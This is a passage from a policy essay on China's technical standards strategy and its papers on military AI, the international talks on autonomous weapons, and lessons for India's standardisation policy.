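According to Rühlig, New IP had already failed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write the internet's main protocols, before it went to the ITU. He calls this forum shopping, which means taking a rejected idea to another body, often under a new name. The ITU probably looked promising because many of its member states want more control over the internet. New IP failed there too, and later reappeared in a limited form at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

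The rejection at the IETF suggests that New IP would have struggled even without the press coverage. Voo and Creemers also doubt the broader claim that China uses standards to export its model of digital authoritarianism, calling it more tenuous than the commercial explanations. Still, a protocol can make censorship easier whatever its designers intended, so governments had reason to examine New IP closely.

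### The response in Brussels and Washington

Rühlig says two shocks made Europe take notice in 2020, New IP and the discovery that China was well ahead in setting standards for lithium batteries. The European Commission published a standardisation strategy in February 2022. Later that year, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, for cybersecurity standards for radio equipment. It would normally have asked ETSI, where companies from outside Europe are strongly represented.

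The Commission reasoned that although these standards are formally voluntary, whoever writes them comes close to writing the law, because a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its product complies with EU law. In December 2022 the EU amended its standardisation regulation so that only national standards bodies could make the key decisions on standards the Commission requests. American companies complained loudly, because they had also been influential in ETSI.

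The EU has kept working with China elsewhere. ETSI's director-general led a delegation to Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen in summer 2025, and SESEC reports that the delegation met China's standards agency to discuss cooperation. The EU's delegation in Beijing describes international standards as "the best avenue for cooperation" in EEAS's *Annual EU-China Standardization Event held in Beijing*.

The American response began with a mistake. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist, which stopped American firms from sharing non-public technology with it. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021) recount in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* that many firms took this to cover standards meetings and stopped attending working groups where Huawei was active. As a result, Huawei faced fewer American engineers in those groups.

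The department created a narrow exemption in 2020, but ten of the fifteen organisations whose submissions Feldgoise and Sheehan read said it wasn't enough. Twelve wanted subsidies for taking part in standards work, since by one estimate an engineer who writes proposals and travels to meetings costs a company $300,000 a year. In 2022 the department extended the exemption to other blacklisted companies, and in 2024 it widened the range of standards work covered. In a national standards strategy in May 2023, the government promised more research funding and broader American participation while leaving industry in the lead. The Trump administration focused more openly on China in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but it also told American officials to use the standards bodies rather than leave them.

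Excluding Chinese firms could also damage the standards bodies. Three of the industry commenters urged Washington not to seek changes to the rules, fearing harm to the bodies' reputation for impartiality, while four supported some intervention. Patents are another reason to keep Chinese firms inside. Companies that contribute patented technology to a standard must normally license it on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and a company shut out of the process may never agree to those terms. Rühlig, who wants Europe to take the political side of standards more seriously, adds that China could use its influence outside the existing bodies if they shut it out. Europe's narrower rule avoids much of this danger because it applies only where a standard supports European law.

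So far the pushback has not slowed China's work in ISO and the IEC. By the regulator's count, China led 285 standards published there in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024. Even if the regulator counts generously, a broad political blockade would surely have been visible in the figures.

### The 2025 targets and the plans to 2030

Officials can clearly claim to have met one of the Outline's four numerical targets for 2025, the 85 percent adoption rate. Rühlig thought in 2023 that this target was far from reality, but by their own count officials passed it comfortably. At the February 2026 press conference they said nothing about the other three, which covered drafting times, technology projects and innovation bases. The broader aim of giving the market an equal role looks closer if one counts association standards, but it is much less certain that a larger market role has improved the standards.

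*2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) reports that the regulator plans to pursue international standards from 2026 to 2030 in new materials, aerospace, the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis, and robots with AI. It also counts 1,740 Chinese proposals to ISO and the IEC over the previous five years, about a third more than in the five years before that. Domestic work for 2026 includes updating standards in ten older industries, such as steel, textiles and cars.

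Officials also promise to be more open. They plan trials in Hainan and other free-trade zones, and want foreign experts to help develop China's own standards. The authorities have drafted new rules on how Chinese organisations take part in ISO and IEC work, according to ANSI.

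## What follows for international AI rules and for India

A standards committee can settle how to measure the error rate of a face-recognition system, but whether the police may use it on a crowd is a political question, which governments answer through laws, treaties and declarations. Norm-setting means shaping the political or ethical rules that states accept for a technology. A country can be good at setting standards and poor at setting norms, or the reverse, because committees need engineers with usable drafts, while norms depend on what other governments will agree to.

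The two overlap. Basu, of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, relays the criticism that China's facial recognition proposals at the ITU strayed from technical specifications into policy, in a body with few experts on human rights or data protection. *High time for Australia and India to step up their tech diplomacy*, in The Strategist, warns that standards concerned mainly with accuracy and security may make a product respectable even when its use violates privacy.

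### Pardhi on China's military AI paper

Pardhi's solo article on AI rules, published in Asia Times, is about norms. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Pardhi wrote that "China sees itself as an important norm-setting actor" and argued that Beijing wanted to look responsible and had taken the lead in shaping the debate.

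Pardhi was sceptical of the paper's contents. China wanted to restrict the military use of AI data, but an army can use a model that someone else trained on civilian data. Face detection used to guard a checkpoint could also be used to identify a leader to kill. She thought a blanket rule was impossible because AI covers so many techniques, most of them with civilian uses, and she feared the paper's caveats might make it "meaningless". The PLA also puts AI at the centre of its plans for future wars.

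She was right about the image, as China (2025) later told the convention's members that it had "consistently taken a responsible and constructive approach" to governing military AI. Her claim about leadership needs qualifying, because a group of government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. China did widen the subject to military AI in general, in what CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) calls the country's first position paper on regulating military AI.

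The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) was harsher, dismissing the paper as "gibberish" that doesn't mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets. That isn't quite fair. The paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, though it doesn't say which systems are relevant.

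China (2022) went into more detail in a working paper on autonomous weapons. As Gerald Mako explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China would ban a weapon only if it had all five of these traits:

- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, with no possibility of human intervention.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
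- It evolves in ways that people can't control.

The ban would not cover a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself but has a working off switch. China would ask only for "appropriate" human involvement in using such a drone. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban.

This definition supports Pardhi's suspicion better than her argument about civilian uses does, because a ban based on it would apply to almost no real weapon. States can regulate technology that has civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, covers chemicals with peaceful uses by banning making or keeping them for use as weapons.

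### Nuclear vocabulary

China's arms-control ambassador, Li Song, spoke of the risk of military AI "proliferation", a word Pardhi associates with nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. She inferred that China sees AI as a weapon of this kind, and that a few countries would end up dictating the rules for it, as they did for nuclear weapons.

The single word "proliferation" is too little evidence for this. Diplomats also use it for the spread of small arms and missiles. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, uses it for autonomous weapons reaching non-state armed groups. China's position paper contains the word once, in a passage on managing risk, and China submitted the paper to a forum for conventional weapons.

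Another part of China's paper does resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. The paper asks states to protect every country's right to "technological progress and peaceful uses" and to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security". But this passage looks like a complaint about American export controls, and it hardly suggests that Beijing wants a few powers to control who gets AI.

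Pardhi also compared China's statement that military AI must never be "a tool to start a war" with a no-first-use pledge. Such a pledge commits a country not to be the first to use a particular weapon, but China's statement is only about who starts the war, so an army could honour it and still use AI from the first hour of a war it considered defensive. Pardhi doubted that a no-first-use promise for AI would be credible.

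### Whether a call for rules signals weakness

Pardhi considered why China would propose regulating military AI while building it. She thought it unlikely that the PLA already had the AI it wanted, though it might expect to have it by the time states agreed on rules. She thought it more likely that Beijing feared it couldn't catch up, or lacked confidence in its abilities. Yet the same article mentions reports that China might be ahead of the United States in putting AI to military use, which makes fear a less obvious motive.

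China kept calling for rules from 2016 to 2026 as its AI improved, which suggests that weakness was not the main reason. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, written for the 2016 review conference, had already expressed humanitarian concern about autonomous weapons. By July 2026 Chinese models were not far behind the best American ones, according to Kotasthane (2026), in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*. Good commercial models don't prove that the PLA is confident, so fear may still have played a part in 2021. But a government has little reason to oppose rules that would ban almost nothing it wants, whether it is ahead or behind.

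*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mostly repeated China's earlier positions. China again asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and mentioned proliferation risks. However, it dropped the restriction on military data that Pardhi had thought unworkable, along with the earlier call for "self-restraint" in research. It also proposed testing military AI according to its level of risk. If states agreed to that, they would need someone to write the tests, which is the kind of work standards committees do.

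An army could also say its weapons were under human control even if nobody approved each strike, as long as humans kept control at a higher level. CNA summarises a PLA Daily article, from around the time of the 2021 paper, whose author expected machines gradually to take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans would do the planning, make final decisions and keep top-level control.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

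China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", which according to Mako means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution urging progress towards such a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

States disagree even on how to define the weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 expert talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because the rules might otherwise not cover weapons that only injure people or damage property.

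In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported. Its principles included human oversight, risk assessment and training, all of which China had recommended in its own papers. China may have objected to the venue, since it prefers to negotiate within the UN. Even so, China wants to lead on norms, and it missed an easy chance to endorse some that it had already recommended.

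The next CCW review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes in detail how the text weakened. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome.

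Early in the week, a clear majority of states supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they settled for an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text. States will therefore start drafting without having decided what the rules should cover or whether they will be legally binding.

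China was more positive than its abstention a year earlier suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists it among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. But as long as Russia was blocking the text, China could sound willing without accepting any limits.

Pardhi predicted that regulation would take a long time because countries' positions differ, and that has held up well. She also predicted that a few powers would dictate the rules, which has not happened. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one powerful state can block a rule, but no small group can impose one.

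### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China has also set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries have agreed to. It began work around the time of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, which Xi Jinping addressed for the first time. Kotasthane, of the Takshashila Institution, calls the organisation "the Belt and Road Initiative for AI", created by China, based there and made up of countries already close to China.

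The comparison fits the membership better than the technology. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can copy. A country that downloads one can run it on its own computers without dealing with a Chinese company, unlike the buyer of a Chinese-built railway. Kotasthane makes this point about India. He also predicts that China will restrict exports of its most advanced open-weight models before 2028, which would make users more dependent on Beijing's permission for newer versions.

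The new organisation somewhat resembles the regional standards forum that China's leaders left out of the Outline, since both would bring friendly countries together under Chinese leadership. But so far the organisation looks like a place for diplomacy and promoting Chinese AI. To create a technical bloc, its members would have to agree on specifications and get companies to build to them.

### Gargeyas's advice to India

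Only Gargeyas gives India detailed advice. In his October 2021 discussion document for the Takshashila Institution, he proposed that India use government machinery to assess and recommend standards, take a bigger part in international bodies, and cooperate with other countries through diplomacy.

Gargeyas was more specific in *India Can Take Lessons From China's Technical Standardisation Strategy*, a column for the Indian news site The Quint. He complained that Indian policy was "fixated on products and their quality" and paid too little attention to how people would use emerging technologies. He wanted companies to develop standards with the state, and business associations to train their members for the work. He also urged India to seek more committee posts, and to share standards with like-minded countries instead of exporting them through infrastructure projects as China does.

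India's history supports the complaint about products. Kaul, in *The Role of Standardization in India’s Economic Development*, a background paper for the World Bank, describes a certification mark that India introduced in the 1950s. Public buyers favoured goods that carried it, and in the early 1960s the government made large steel plants certify everything they produced. Such work could be useful, as in the late 1960s, when India had 60 percent of the world jute market and new standards cut the number of grades from 80 to 16. But Kaul agrees that for decades planners underrated standards as a route to technological leadership.

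Much of what Gargeyas recommended was already official policy, though. India had published a national standardisation strategy in 2018, which StandICT.eu's *Geopolitics of ICT Standardisation* summarises. The government wanted leadership positions in international forums, participation by everyone with a stake in standards, and a fund to help experts and smaller firms join committees. By 2021 India needed people and money to carry out the existing strategy more than it needed a new one.

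China's later experience also counts against part of Gargeyas's advice. He wanted Indian business groups to write their own standards, as China's associations do, but the Chinese associations have since published far more standards than most buyers can judge. He did see this danger, and suggested a better filing system to weed out excessive standards. He also hoped that a group of like-minded countries could gain "considerable leverage" in international bodies, but if the group voted together, it would be doing what critics accuse China of doing.

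### India's record in the standards bodies

India has been in ISO since the beginning. In 1946 other countries elected it to the new organisation's council and gave it responsibility for standards on mica and shellac. Its present work is closer to what Gargeyas had in mind. By May 2024 India headed SC 7, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on software and systems engineering. It also has experts in every working group of JTC 1, the parent committee, and is a voting member of SC 42, the AI subcommittee.

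Researchers from TECHtonics, a project at Humboldt University in Berlin, met more than 20 Indian standards experts in November 2025. TECHtonics' *Visit to Shiv Nadar University* mentions Indian successes in 5G, software services and AI.

India's telecommunications standards society developed 5Gi, a variant of 5G designed to cover larger areas in the countryside. The ITU approved it in 2020, but Indian mobile operators feared that a separate standard would make phones and equipment more expensive. The society then agreed to merge 5Gi into the 3GPP specifications. India gave up its own standard but got some of its technology into the global one, a much better result than China had with WAPI.

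New Delhi also hosted the ITU's standardization assembly in October 2024, the IEC's general meeting in September 2025, and an international AI summit in February 2026. These meetings bring attention and contacts, but no additional votes. India may gain more from sharing the digital systems it has built for public services, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes as part of India's technology diplomacy. India builds these systems on open standards, so a country that copies one may also adopt its specifications.

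India aims to own 10 percent of all 6G patents and make a sixth of the contributions to the standard. The patent target is ambitious, because Indian companies own few of the patents essential to earlier generations of mobile networks. Kotasthane notes that a fifth of the world's chip designers are in India, and that the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them all have design centres there. But many of these designers work for foreign companies, which usually own the patents on their employees' inventions. The contributions target could reward quantity over quality, as China's subsidies do.

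The supply of experts is another constraint. At a StandICT.eu webinar in 2024, Anupam Agrawal of Tata Consultancy Services called for incentives for people who write standards, more academics in the work, and greater recognition of standard-essential patents. Small firms struggle to take part, even though the authorities have lowered membership fees and set aside money for attending meetings. Online participation reduces travel costs, but employers still have to give up engineers' time.

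India's partnerships look more practical than the bloc Gargeyas imagined. The European standards bodies have cooperation agreements with their Indian counterparts. Australia paid for a project in which Basu's institute and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute set out to write a guide to AI standards negotiations for delegates from both countries. Projects like this address India's shortage of trained people without requiring anyone to coordinate votes.

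Such partners don't necessarily agree with India on norms. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, India, Japan and Singapore favoured a narrower description, covering only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. India and Israel also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states supported. Neither India nor China was among the 42 countries, many of them European, that said they were ready to move towards negotiations.

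### Whether China's model suits India

The main objection to learning from China is that India can't use many of its tools. Beijing can grade provincial governments on their standards work, but Indian states answer to their own voters, and India has no equipment maker comparable to Huawei to send large teams into 3GPP. Kaul adds that India has used standards mainly for social and economic goals such as reducing poverty and developing rural areas, while richer countries have used them to become market leaders. India's early standards system was also largely government-led, so more state direction could strengthen the habits that Gargeyas wants to change.

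Chaudhuri (2020), in the Carnegie India commentary *On India’s Role in Technology Standards*, thinks India could play a leading role in international data governance, but only if it backs away from protectionism.

Gargeyas partly answers this objection, because above all he wants India to give companies and associations a larger role, as China's reforms did. He wants India to build alliances in a way he thinks China can't. But he also recommends stronger enforcement and supervision of standards in critical technologies, and the objection does apply to that. If India enforced its own specifications in a fast-moving field, it could repeat China's mistake with WAPI.

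India has another reason to avoid separate standards. Kotasthane places it on the Western side in semiconductors and critical minerals, but wants it to remain free to use open-weight AI models from any country, including China. Using Chinese models is much easier if they run on Western chips and the models and chips follow the same international standards.
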